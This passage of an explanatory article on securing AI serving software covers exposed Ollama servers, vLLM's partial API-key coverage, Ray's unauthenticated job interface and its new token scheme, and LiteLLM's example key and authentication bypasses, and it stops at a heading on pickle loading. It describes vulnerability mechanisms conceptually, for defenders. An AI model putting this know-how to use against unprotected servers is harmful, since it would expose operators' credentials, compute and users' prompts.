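# Hardening the AI software stack: secure defaults, isolation and memory safety

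## The software that runs AI models and why it is easy to attack

The AI software stack is the software between the hardware and an AI application. It includes the drivers that operate graphics processors (GPUs), the frameworks that do the arithmetic, the loaders that read model files, the servers that answer requests, the gateways in front of those servers and the schedulers that spread work over many machines. Hardening the stack means changing these programs, or the environment they run in, so that an attacker can do less harm through them.

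Much of this software started out on private networks, among colleagues, and people later connected it to the public internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the entire IPv4 address range daily for a year, looking for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. They found 10,473 openly reachable Ollama servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. They counted 152,137 different addresses over the year, but the number of separate machines is probably lower because rented cloud machines often change address.

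### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a company runs a freely downloadable language model on its own GPUs, and an employee's app sends it a question with a picture attached.

The request may go first to a model gateway, a program that receives requests for many models or providers and forwards them. LiteLLM, for example, puts more than 100 providers behind one address. Each app or person gets a "virtual key" with a budget, while the real provider keys stay in the gateway. Both the request and the key attached to it come from outside. This setup is safe only if nobody except the administrators can change the gateway's settings or read the keys it stores.

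The inference server comes next. It holds the trained model in memory and answers requests over the network. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how this widely used open-source server divides the work among several processes. An API server process receives the request, cuts the text into tokens and loads the picture. An engine core process decides which requests run together. One worker process per GPU loads the model's weights and does the computing, so a machine with four GPUs runs six processes.

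The app may send the picture as a web address, which the server then fetches. According to vLLM's *Security* page, a malicious user could supply an address inside the company's own network, and the server would send the request from inside that network, where the user has no direct access. Clients can also send arrays of numbers with a declared shape, and a few hundred bytes can unpack into hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now caps the unpacked size by default, but it restricts web addresses only if the operator lists the permitted domains.

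Users of a shared server are also outsiders to each other. The server batches their requests together and reuses stored intermediate results (the KV cache) to save time. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that sent many overlapping, valid requests to vLLM and a similar server, SGLang. In some cases, one user's data corrupted another user's answer. In another, one user's requests stalled everyone else's while the server reported no error.

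The workers hand the arithmetic to a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. According to *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), code on the ordinary processor mostly schedules work and moves data, while the GPU holds and transforms the users' data. The outside material at this layer is the model itself. The framework's developers assume that the operator trusts whoever made the model as much as the author of any other program on the machine.

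The GPU driver sits below the framework, and part of it runs inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices for every other program on the machine. To open a file or use a GPU, an ordinary program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. An attacker who has taken over the framework can choose the code and data it passes to the driver. GPUs can also have bugs, and TensorFlow's developers warn that these might let an attacker leave malicious code running or tamper with other users' applications.

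If the model runs on a cluster, a scheduler had decided which machines would run the workers before the employee asked anything. Schedulers execute the code they are given, and the developers of Ray, one of the most common, expect users to run it on a safe network and give it only trusted code. Somebody had also downloaded the model file, often from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload files.

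### Four recurring weaknesses

The same mostly mundane faults occur at several of these layers: services that accept requests from anyone, model files that can run code, native code that relies on sizes written in a file, and processes that hold broad credentials. *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), argues that the worst risks in AI software tend to be leaked keys and unauthenticated access to expensive computing resources, and are seldom the injection flaws that ordinary web scanners look for.

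Authentication checks who is making a request, usually with a password or secret key. Ollama has none built in. When installed directly on a computer, it accepts connections only from programs on that computer, which is a sensible default. But the standard instructions for running its official Docker image open it to every network the machine is on, and tutorials often tell users to make the same change by hand. As Xu and colleagues note, anyone who can connect can also download, copy and delete models. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader count by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software. It found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2% required any login at the web level. Even servers that have a key may not apply it everywhere, as with vLLM, whose key protects only some of its web addresses.

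Model files can also carry malicious code. A program saves a model by turning its objects into bytes, and loads it by rebuilding the objects from those bytes, a step called deserialization. If the file holds only numbers and their arrangement, the loader does little more than copy them. Pickle, Python's built-in format, is far more flexible, and loading a pickle file can run whatever code its author put there. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns of this and describes pickle as the default format for PyTorch weights. TensorFlow models carry a similar risk because they are graphs of operations, and TensorFlow's developers tell users to assume that an untrusted graph can execute anything. The documentation of Apache Spark, a data-processing system with its own machine-learning models, compares loading an untrusted model to running a program downloaded from the internet.

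*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security issues that developers reported in AI projects, includes 85 cases of unsafe deserialization.

 Safer formats exist, but *PickleBall* (2025) found pickle models still common on Hugging Face, with monthly downloads rising.

A model file can be dangerous even if it contains no code. Python is slow, so the heavy computation happens in native code, written in languages such as C++ and CUDA that compile to machine instructions. These languages generally lack memory safety, meaning they don't stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is entitled to use. Suppose one field in a model file gives the length of an array and another gives the number of values to copy into it. The loader uses the first field to reserve memory and the second to decide how much to copy. If the second number is larger and the programmer wrote no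 check, the copy runs past the end of the array into adjacent memory. This may crash the program or, in bad cases, let an attacker run code on the machine. In *AI Security at Scale*, a conference talk about flaws of this kind in several inference programs, Keys points out that each field can be valid by itself while the combination is unsafe.

TensorFlow's developers consider only a handful of file formats, including PNG, GIF and WAV, safe to accept from untrusted sources. They say users should isolate the processing of files in any other format.

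How far an attacker can get through any of these flaws depends on credentials, which are secrets that grant access to something, such as a cloud account or a paid model. Gateways collect credentials by design, so an attacker who takes over a gateway can also reach the services behind it, as the security company Wiz warns in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. Attackers don't always need a flaw. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, as reported in The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Inference servers also spread credentials. When vLLM runs across several machines under Ray, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers. Operators often keep access tokens in those variables, and vLLM's developers advise them to exclude such secrets by name.

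Security researchers track known software vulnerabilities by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for each one. Shi and colleagues list 31 CVEs for vLLM, 18 for PyTorch and 439 for TensorFlow. PyTorch has far fewer than TensorFlow despite having more code (2.4 million lines against 1.9 million), so these counts are a poor guide to which is safer. They depend heavily on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities and on what each project accepts as one.

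### How research tools got this way

These habits made sense where they began. In a research group that shares a cluster behind a firewall, every user is a colleague who may already run any code on the machines, so a login between two of the group's own programs would protect very little. Pickle saved researchers the trouble of designing a file format. Since training and serving large models is expensive, developers put speed first.

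PyTorch can split work across machines. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the components that do this have no authorization and send messages unencrypted "for performance reasons". Anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. TensorFlow's developers give the same reason for the same choice in their own server. Performance seems a better reason to leave out encryption, which adds work to every message, than to leave out a single check of who is opening a connection.

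These projects therefore don't treat many of the weaknesses as bugs. PyTorch's developers don't count the dangers of untrusted models and open networks as vulnerabilities. Neither do the volunteers behind llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, who tell users in their *Security Policy* to run untrusted models in isolation and keep the program's server off untrusted networks. This position is defensible, because frameworks are meant to run code and their developers cannot know which code an operator trusts. But the policy protects only operators who read it and have the skill to act on it, and Yang and colleagues observe that individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run this software.

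This software is also hard for outside reviewers to keep up with. Shi and colleagues count about 7,500 changes to vLLM's code in a single year and 244 software libraries that it loads while running.

### Prevention, access control and containment

Defenders can remove a flaw, keep attackers away from it, or limit what happens once an attacker gets through.

Prevention means removing the flaw, whether by using a file format that cannot carry code, checking a declared size, rewriting software in a memory-safe language, or applying a patch. It works against all attackers, including those who already have a login, but only for flaws that somebody has found or designed out. Zhao and colleagues tested each server for just eight hours and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed 10. Owners also have to install the patches. For five known Ollama vulnerabilities,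 Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the affected addresses were upgraded in place. These figures are very low, even though the method would miss any owners who upgraded and moved to a new address at the same time.

Access control limits who can reach a server and what they can send, using authentication, a firewall, or a proxy that forwards only approved kinds of request. It can protect an unpatched server from most of the internet, including against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. It does not stop a customer with a valid key from sending harmful requests. It also does not stop a malicious model file, because the operator downloads the file themselves.

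Containment limits what a program can reach after an attacker has taken it over. The usual tool is a container, a packaged process with its own view of files and network. A container still shares its host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw that the process can trigger through a system call may expose the whole machine. The PyTorch documentation for TorchServe, an older inference server, warns that loading an untrusted model inside a container does not guarantee isolation. Stronger sandboxes put a second kernel, or a program that does a kernel's job, between the process and the machine.

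A sandbox must leave a program the access it needs for its normal work, so an attacker who takes over the program gets that access too. In a gateway, this includes the provider keys, and in an inference server, it includes every user's prompts. Shi and colleagues showed this by taking over an old version of vLLM through a known flaw and changing how it assigned stored data to requests. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and the server replied to both with "Hello, Alice!" The data never had to leave the server's process and GPU, so sandboxing the server would not have stopped the leak. Fixing the flaw would have stopped it, and giving Alice and Bob separate servers might have too.

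## Adding authentication to Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work over many machines. Teams use it to process data and to train and serve models, on anything from one computer to thousands. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* put its downloads at more than 237 million. For most of its history, Ray had no built-in login. Its developers are adding one over several releases, and much of the difficulty has been to avoid breaking existing clusters.

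### The original design and the dispute over it

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and usually some worker nodes, which do most of the computing. A user sends the head node a job, meaning a program and the command that starts it, and Ray runs it on the cluster. The head node also provides a dashboard, a web page for watching and managing jobs. Until late 2025, open-source Ray did not check who was using the dashboard or the interfaces behind it (Saglam, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, 2025). Operators could put a firewall or a login proxy in front of the cluster, but anyone who got past those, or found a cluster without them, could run any code on it.

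Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found this in August 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022. According to Bishop Fox, an intruder could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information and get operating-system access to every node. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, the intruder could also try to steal the machines' cloud credentials. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

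Anyscale, the company behind Ray, did not accept that the missing login was a vulnerability. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it reported fixes for the other four issues that researchers had published, which it insisted on calling bugs. SecurityWeek quoted Bishop Fox's complaint that Anyscale had closed its reports because it considered remote code execution without a login intentional. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, still marks the CVE as disputed and records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation rules out use beyond a strictly controlled network.

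Anyscale had a point. Ray is designed to run submitted code, so there was no faulty line to correct, and a person with legitimate access to a cluster can do everything the CVE describes. On that view, the network is the security boundary, and an operator who exposes Ray to the internet has made the mistake. Bishop Fox agreed about what Ray did but argued that such a powerful program should authenticate its users, because some operators will misconfigure the network, and one wrong firewall setting should not be enough to give an outsider control of a cluster.

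Many operators made this mistake, and Wiz dates the first exploitation to September 2023. The security company Oligo called the attacks ShadowRay. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933 · Anyscale · Anyscale Ray* describes attackers who submitted jobs to mine cryptocurrency on the clusters' GPUs, extracted sensitive data, set up lasting access and spread automatically to further victims. They didn't need a clever exploit, because the job interface accepted code from anyone.

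Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the argument for relying on a controlled network alone, because it affected Ray even on a developer's own laptop. As Saglam explained in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could send commands to Ray, because the browser was already inside the network boundary. Ray had tried to block browsers by checking how the sender identified itself, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that identification. Ray's developers replaced the check in version 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025. Attackers evidently still found older versions to exploit. On August 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Authentication would have blocked this attack too, since the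 page could neither read nor guess a secret token.

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced such a token, but left it switched off. That prompted a second CVE, which described the unauthenticated default itself as the flaw. The CVE Program rejected it because, according to the notice in NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model and the report conflicted with the existing CVE. By then, Anyscale's developers were already building what the critics had asked for.

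### How the token works

Ray uses a bearer token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. Every node and client in a cluster holds a copy of the same token and attaches it to its requests. The receiving program compares it with the token the cluster started with.

Ray looks for the token in three places and uses the first one it finds:

1. the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_TOKEN`, which holds the token itself;
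2. the environment variable `RAY_AUTH_TOKEN_PATH`, which holds the location of a file containing it;
3. the file `~/.ray/auth_token` in the user's home directory.

If the second variable points to a file that is missing or empty, Ray stops with an error instead of checking the third place. This prevents a typo from silently selecting a different token. Ray's documentation recommends the default file where possible, partly because people are less likely to commit it to a repository by accident. It also advises against putting the token directly in an environment variable, where other code can read it. On a cluster that runs vLLM, for example, the workers would normally get a copy of the token.

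Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design document for developers, describes how clients send the token. Programs send it in the standard "Authorization" header of each request. A person using the dashboard pastes it into a dialog, and the browser keeps it for up to 30 days in a cookie that scripts on the page cannot read. Some proxies strip the standard header, so Ray also accepts the token in a custom header.

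The dashboard and the internal services check the token. These services include the global control service, which keeps the cluster's records, and the raylets, which manage the individual nodes. Some traffic between programs on the same node is exempt. Most internal services inherit the check from shared code, so a new one gets it automatically. But Ray's developers have to add the check to each new web service by hand, and if they forget, that service will accept requests without a token.

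A cluster rejects any node or client that presents the wrong token, and one with no token fails before it connects. From version 2.61, the connection also fails if only one side has authentication switched on, whichever side that is. An unprotected cluster therefore rejects a client that has authentication switched on, even though it would accept a client with no token. This is probably meant to show the client's owner that the cluster is open, so that they don't assume the token protects it. The same check can affect operators who put their own login proxy in front of an open cluster. If the proxy adds an authorization header, the dashboard rejects its requests until the operator configures the proxy to remove the header.

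### Why the change took three steps

A small cluster might have a head node, two workers and a laptop that submits jobs. Under the old design, the operator only had to start Ray on the head node and give each worker the head node's address, and the machines shared no secret.

Now suppose an upgrade switched authentication on for all four machines. None of them has a token, so nothing can connect. Letting each machine create its own would not help, because the tokens wouldn't match. Someone has to create one token on the head node and copy it to both workers and the laptop before starting the cluster. If they forget the second worker, the cluster starts with only one. The laptop's owner may already have a token in the default file from running Ray locally, and it won't match the cluster's. They can overwrite it, or keep the cluster's token in a separate file and tell Ray where to look. Any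 monitoring system that collects the cluster's performance figures also needs a copy of the token.

This problem doesn't arise on a single computer, because every program that runs under the same user account reads the same file. Ray can create a token the first time and reuse it, and most users will notice only a line in the log. The developers therefore turned on authentication for local clusters first and left multi-machine clusters for later.

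| | Ray 2.52 | Ray 2.59 | Ray 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that starts its own local cluster | Off unless the user turns it on | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On; Ray creates a token if there is none |
| Head node started by hand | Off unless the user turns it on | On if a token exists; otherwise starts open, with a warning | On; does not start without a token |
| Worker started by hand | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on | On; does not start without a token |

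In 2.59, the middle stage, a head node switches on authentication if it finds a token, but a worker ignores any token unless the user has set an environment variable. According to Ray's documentation for that stage, a worker without the setting cannot join a protected head node even when both run on the same machine. Since local scripts now create tokens automatically, a user could run an unrelated script on the head node, restart the cluster a week later and find that the workers no longer connect.

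Ray 2.61, the final step, was not yet out on November 29, 2026, though its documentation already described authentication as the default for every cluster. The newest version on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, was 2.60.1. In mid-August Saglam still described the token as opt-in and gave no date for a change, so version 2.59 must have come out between then and late November. For now, an operator who starts a head node by hand without a token still gets an open cluster and a warning.

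### What a retrofit has to provide

Ray's developers had to change a default that other people's systems depended on, and much of the work went beyond the authentication token itself.

Ray's developers automated the creation of the authentication token wherever one program controls all the machines. The `ray up` command, Ray's cluster launcher, rents machines and sets up Ray on them. In Ray 2.59, its users had to create a token themselves and add two settings to a configuration file. In 2.61, the launcher creates the token if necessary and sends it to the head node, which passes it to every worker it launches, including those it adds later when the load grows. KubeRay, which runs Ray on the container-management system Kubernetes, can do much the same. According to Ray's guide for KubeRay, when a user turns on authentication, KubeRay generates a random token, stores it as a Kubernetes secret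 and gives it to every Ray container.

The developers also deliberately left automatic token creation out of some commands. A head node started by hand never creates a token, because the workers would have no way to get it. Instead, it stops and prints the command the operator needs to run.

Many people will first learn about the token when something stops working, so error messages matter more than usual. Before version 2.61, a script that the cluster rejected kept retrying and then reported a general connection error. Now it fails at once with an authentication error whose message includes the fix. The developers defined the new error as a subtype of the old one, so existing programs that handle connection errors still catch it. But when Ray runs on top of Apache Spark, operators have to copy the token by hand, and if the workers don't have a copy, the error takes about two minutes to appear.

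Operators also need warning. The 2.59 documentation says to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61, and head nodes that start without authentication log a message about it. But only people who install 2.59 or 2.60 and read the logs will see these warnings. A team that upgrades once a year may go straight from a version with no warnings to one that will not start.

Such a team can opt out by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every node and client. The head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on it. Operators with a properly isolated network can therefore keep Anyscale's original design, but a cluster is open only if someone chooses to disable authentication. Some will presumably do so just to make an error go away. A narrower setting that exempts only the performance metrics may make this less common, since an operator with a broken monitoring system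 can use it instead of disabling authentication entirely.

### What the token leaves unprotected

Tokens do not expire, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. To change it, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and update every client. Ray stores the token in a plain text file, so anyone who can read the file can use the cluster. The documentation advises users to restrict the file to their own account.

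The token also crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, or sends the traffic through an encrypted tunnel or private network. Anyone who can watch the traffic can copy the token and use it to submit jobs. Ray's documentation therefore warns against exposing a cluster directly to the internet with only a token to protect it.

Because everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, Ray cannot distinguish between them, and an operator cannot revoke one person's access without changing the token for everybody. The cluster launcher also reuses any token it finds on the user's machine, so by default all the clusters a user launches have the same token. Anyone who steals it from one cluster can get into the others.

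Since Ray 2.55, Kubernetes users have been able to replace the shared token with Kubernetes role-based access control, a system of rules about what each account may do. Users present their own Kubernetes credentials, and Ray uses Kubernetes to verify their identity and check whether they may use that cluster. An administrator can revoke one person's access by deleting one rule, though according to Ray's guide this may take up to five minutes to work because Ray caches recent approvals. The permission covers the whole cluster, so a user who has it can still run any code there. Like the shared token, the credentials need TLS or a secure network.

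Red Hat secures Ray at the network level in OpenShift AI 3.0, its commercial AI platform. For every Ray cluster that users create there, network rules block traffic from other workloads, and mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, encrypts traffic between the cluster's machines. Only people logged in to the platform can use the dashboard. The platform thus enforces the controlled network that Anyscale had always told users to build, and adds the encryption that Ray's token lacks. Someone who installs Ray from PyPI on rented machines still has to arrange these protections themselves. Red Hat has begun contributing the changes to KubeRay, which would make them available to Kubernetes users elsewhere.

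## Access control in inference servers and model gateways

Many inference servers and model gateways can already check a key, whereas Ray's developers had to build a login from scratch. Three settings determine whether a stranger can use a server or gateway: the network address it listens on, whether it requires a key, and which routes the key covers. A route is the part of a web address that selects one of the server's functions. In vLLM, for example, `/v1/chat/completions` answers a chat message and `/health` reports whether the server is running.

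### Address, key and routes

Every computer has a loopback address, 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same machine can reach. A server that listens only on this address cannot be reached from the network, whatever its other settings. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's addresses, including any that face the internet. Ollama listens on loopback by default, but LiteLLM's *Quick Start* shows the gateway listening on 0.0.0.0 when a user starts it from the command line, which leaves only a firewall or an access key to keep outsiders out.

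The defaults for keys vary widely.

| Software | Key required by default? | What the key covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | No; it has no built-in key | Nothing |
| vLLM 0.33.0 | No; the operator can set one | Routes that start with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere` |
| LiteLLM, current Docker setup | Yes; the setup commands generate one | All routes except a list of public ones |
| TorchServe, no longer maintained | Yes; the server generates three | One key each for using models, managing models and issuing new keys |

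LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describes settings that let operators make a route public, reserve it for administrators or remove it from the gateway. If operators don't list the allowed routes, the gateway exposes all of them.

### A key that covers some routes

Even if an operator sets a key in vLLM, people without it may still be able to use the model. vLLM requires the key only for requests whose path begins with one of the four prefixes in the table.

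vLLM's developers list the unprotected routes in their security documentation and tell operators not to rely on the key alone. They single out `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and runs the same functions as the protected routes. Anyone who can reach it can use the model for free. Other open routes can pause the server, cancel requests in progress or change the model's weights.

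Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested this with version 0.33.0 on November 9, 2026. With no GPU available, Chaudary ran vLLM's real key-checking code in front of stand-in routes that returned a fixed reply. Without a key, a request to `/v1/chat/completions` got an "unauthorized" error, but the same request to `/invocations` went through, as did a request to `/metrics`, which in a real server reports the model's name and how busy it is. The test did not use a complete server, but the result matches the documentation, and Chaudary confirmed in the source code that `/invocations` leads to the real inference functions.

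It is reasonable to exempt health checks from authentication, because a load balancer has to make them and giving it a key would only create another copy that could leak. The reason for exempting a second endpoint that gives access to the model is less clear, unless the developers expected a hosting platform to check callers first.

In version 0.20.0, vLLM's key protected only routes under `/v1`. By 0.26.0, it also protected `/v2` and `/inference`, and vLLM added `/cohere` later. But a new route, including one added by a plugin, is still open unless its path starts with a listed prefix. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* describes a similar arrangement in another inference server, where an optional key can restrict the text-generating routes that start with `/v3`.

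### Why an allowlist closes the gap

vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy, such as nginx, in front of the server. The proxy receives requests on the server's behalf and forwards only those on an allowlist of routes that outsiders may use. If a company's app needs only chat, the list might contain just `/v1/chat/completions`. vLLM still checks the key on requests for that route, and the proxy answers all others with an error. When Chaudary put nginx with such a list in front of the test routes, the requests to `/invocations` and `/metrics` that had worked without a key got a "not found" error.

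vLLM's own check lists what to protect, so anything its developers leave out stays open. An allowlist lists what to open, so a forgotten route stays closed, and so does any route that a later version adds. The two kinds of mistake also come to light differently. If the operator leaves a necessary route off the allowlist, a feature breaks and somebody complains. If a sensitive route falls outside vLLM's prefixes, everything works normally and nobody has a reason to look.

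The proxy helps only if clients can't bypass it, so the operator has to make vLLM listen on loopback or a private address, or block its port with a firewall. If the operator enables gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call each other's functions, vLLM also opens a second port. That port has no authentication, and an allowlist in front of the web port doesn't protect it.

An allowlist doesn't identify who is sending a permitted request, so vLLM's developers advise operators to add authentication, rate limits and logging at the proxy. Authentication at the proxy is also worth having because vLLM's own key check has failed before. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, attackers could use vLLM's protected routes without the key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. Chaudary explains that the check derived the path partly from a header the sender controls, so it could approve one route while the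 server ran another.

### LiteLLM's example key

In LiteLLM, the "master key" is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on authentication. Until version 1.82.0, released in February 2026, a gateway without a master key treated every request as coming from an administrator.

LiteLLM's setup file included an example master key, `sk-1234`, with a comment saying it was a placeholder for local evaluation and should be replaced before any real use. The Hacker News reports that Wiz's February scan found 294 gateways that accepted this key, of which 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key. The other 103 still used the example key. A better example would therefore have helped only about a third of these operators, while the rest needed software that refuses to run without a key.

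Anyone with the master key can read the stored provider keys and every prompt that passes through the gateway. Before version 1.82.0, they could also run their own code on the gateway, because LiteLLM did not properly confine the Python filters that administrators submitted. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), Wiz's account of the research, describes this as root-level remote code execution. LiteLLM's developers rated the flaw's severity 2.1 out of 10 because exploiting it requires a high-privilege account. That rating makes sense only if no one but administrators has the master key, which was not true of the 294 gateways.

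LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key, much as Anyscale had excluded open networks for Ray. The developers changed the setup anyway. When Wiz published its findings on September 9, 2026, the guide still used the key `sk-1234`. The current guide, LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, has users paste a command that generates a long random key, and the gateway won't start without one. The command adds one line to the setup and doesn't require users to make any decisions.

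The new setup doesn't change existing gateways. Their operators have to replace the old key themselves, which they can do without upgrading. LiteLLM's simpler setup has no database, which virtual keys need, so every app that uses such a gateway must hold the master key. The gateway also cannot enforce a spending limit.

### LiteLLM's authentication bypass

LiteLLM also supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The MCP route has separate authentication code because it accepts either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM passes the outside token on for that service to check.

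Shriki traced a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to the way LiteLLM's code distinguished its own keys from tokens for outside services. The code assumed that any credential that was not a valid LiteLLM key was an outside token, and let the request continue with an empty identity. It never confirmed that an outside service would check the token, so a made-up one worked. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways.

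The bypass gave the intruder access to the tools that the organisation had opened to all its users, but not administrator rights. LiteLLM's documentation recommends opening low-risk tools, such as internal knowledge bases and calendars, to all users, but these may still contain information that a company wants only its staff to read.

The fix makes the gateway check where a request is going. According to the security company Corgea, LiteLLM now passes on an unrecognised token only if the tool's server uses OAuth2, the kind of login that issues such tokens. It refuses if it can't identify the server, or if a request names several servers and any of them uses another kind of login.

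LiteLLM's developers released this fix in version 1.84.0 in April 2026. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz first saw attackers use the flaw on its honeypots (decoy servers set up to watch attackers) on July 7, one day before the CVE was published. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2.

A valid key can also grant more access than the operator intended. In October 2026, the security company Check Point described two flaws that let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM gateway take it over. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, explains that one flaw was in a function that changes the gateway's configuration. LiteLLM authenticated the user but did not check whether that user had permission to make the change. Version 1.83.9 fixed both flaws.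 Operators who hand out virtual keys widely had the most reason to upgrade, since any key holder could potentially gain administrator control on older versions.

### TorchServe's good default on abandoned software

TorchServe, an older server for PyTorch models, probably has the most careful default of the four in the table. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, the server creates three keys when it starts and writes them to a file. The inference key lets its holder use models that are already loaded, and the management key lets its holder add and remove models. The third key only lets its holder generate replacements for the other two, which expire after 60 minutes unless the operator chooses another period. TorchServe deletes the file when it shuts down.

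This design avoids several weaknesses of Ray's token. An app that only sends prompts doesn't need permission to load models, and a stolen inference key soon expires. However, every client needs a new key each hour, which may tempt operators to lengthen that period or turn authentication off.

The same page now opens with a notice that nobody actively maintains TorchServe and that its developers plan no further security patches. The keys will still stop a stranger who finds the server, but they won't help if somebody discovers a flaw in the key check. Both vLLM and LiteLLM have needed patches for such flaws. An operator who chose TorchServe for its secure default has good reason to move to a maintained server, even one that takes more work to lock down.

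### Counting exposed servers

Security companies and academics have published very different counts of AI servers on the public internet. For Ollama alone, the counts range from about 1,100 to about 300,000.

The lowest figure, 1,100 servers, comes from Cisco's Talos team, which searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. The team found most of them within ten minutes, according to Tailscale, which sells private networking software, so this was a quick sample. *Silent Brothers*, a study that the security company SentinelOne published with the internet-scanning company Censys in January 2026, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The highest figure is an estimate by the security company Cyera, which NewMaxx (2026) quotes in an article about a memory leak in Ollama.

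Much of the spread comes from how long each study ran. SentinelOne saw 36% of its hosts only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. Xu and colleagues, who scanned daily, also found more than nine times as many servers over the year as on the last day. More than half of SentinelOne's hosts were on the kind of networks that serve homes, where addresses often change, so it probably counted many machines more than once. An attacker looking for servers on a given day would probably find closer to 20,000 than 175,000.

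Totals for AI software depend on which products the researchers include. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, a workflow tool that connects AI models to other services and stores the credentials for them. An earlier Censys preview put the total about 10% higher, at over 294,000 addresses, but showed almost the same growth, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than the total.

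When Wiz repeated its LiteLLM scan in August, it found more than 85,000 gateways, up from 3,074. Wiz believes that most were honeypots or test systems, so it is unclear whether the share of gateways that accept the example key has risen or fallen.

Mysterium VPN found that only 2% of exposed AI endpoints had a login at the web level, but strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%. A vLLM server with a key still answers `/health` and `/version` to anyone, so a scanner that tried only those routes would find no login. A scanner that tried only `/v1/chat/completions` would record the same server as protected and miss `/invocations`, which the key doesn't protect.

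Intruder, which sells vulnerability-scanning software, sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied, which proves that strangers could use those servers. The rest may have been behind a login, or too slow or overloaded to answer. Intruder's figure doesn't show a rise from the 18% that Cisco found in September 2025, although Intruder says the share is rising. Cisco's figure was a share of all the exposed servers it found, many of which had no model loaded. Those servers aren't safe either, since Cisco's team warned that outsiders could upload a model to them.

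Scans show even less about what an intruder could reach. Nearly half of the hosts SentinelOne studied advertised "tool calling", the ability to ask other software to act. The label means that the model supports tool calling, and probably doesn't show that anyone has connected it to a tool. SentinelOne also could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method, which makes it hard to warn the owners. Internet scans miss servers that are open only inside a company, where an employee or an intruder on the network can still use them.

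### Should local tools work without setup?

There is a good argument for tools that run without configuration. A beginner with one laptop wants to install a program and ask a model a question. A key would protect little, because other programs under the same user account could usually read it from disk. Each extra setup step also gives people a reason to choose another tool. On this view, Ollama's developers made the right choice, and whoever later connects the program to a network is responsible for securing it.

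A developer can keep that convenience without leaving the server open to the network. Ollama listens on the loopback address by default, which requires no setup. Containers make this harder because a server inside one has to listen beyond the container's own loopback address for programs on the host to reach it. Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses unless the user specifies one. Setup instructions could tell Docker to publish it on the host's loopback address, which adds a few characters to a command that most people copy anyway.

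Binding a server only to loopback does not stop attacks that go through a developer's own browser, like the one on Ray. A generated key, like the one Ray now creates for local clusters, also protects against these attacks, and LiteLLM's new setup shows that the same approach can work for a gateway.

Software can also reject a key that is obviously a placeholder. DeltaLLM, a smaller gateway, will not start with values such as "change-me". LiteLLM could apply the same test to `sk-1234` when an operator upgrades an old gateway. Some gateways would then stop working until their operators chose a new key, the same kind of disruption that Ray's developers spent several releases trying to reduce.

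## Loading model files without running code hidden in them

A login cannot stop a malicious model file, so operators depend on what the file format allows and how strictly the loading program reads the file. Scanning files beforehand helps to some extent.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

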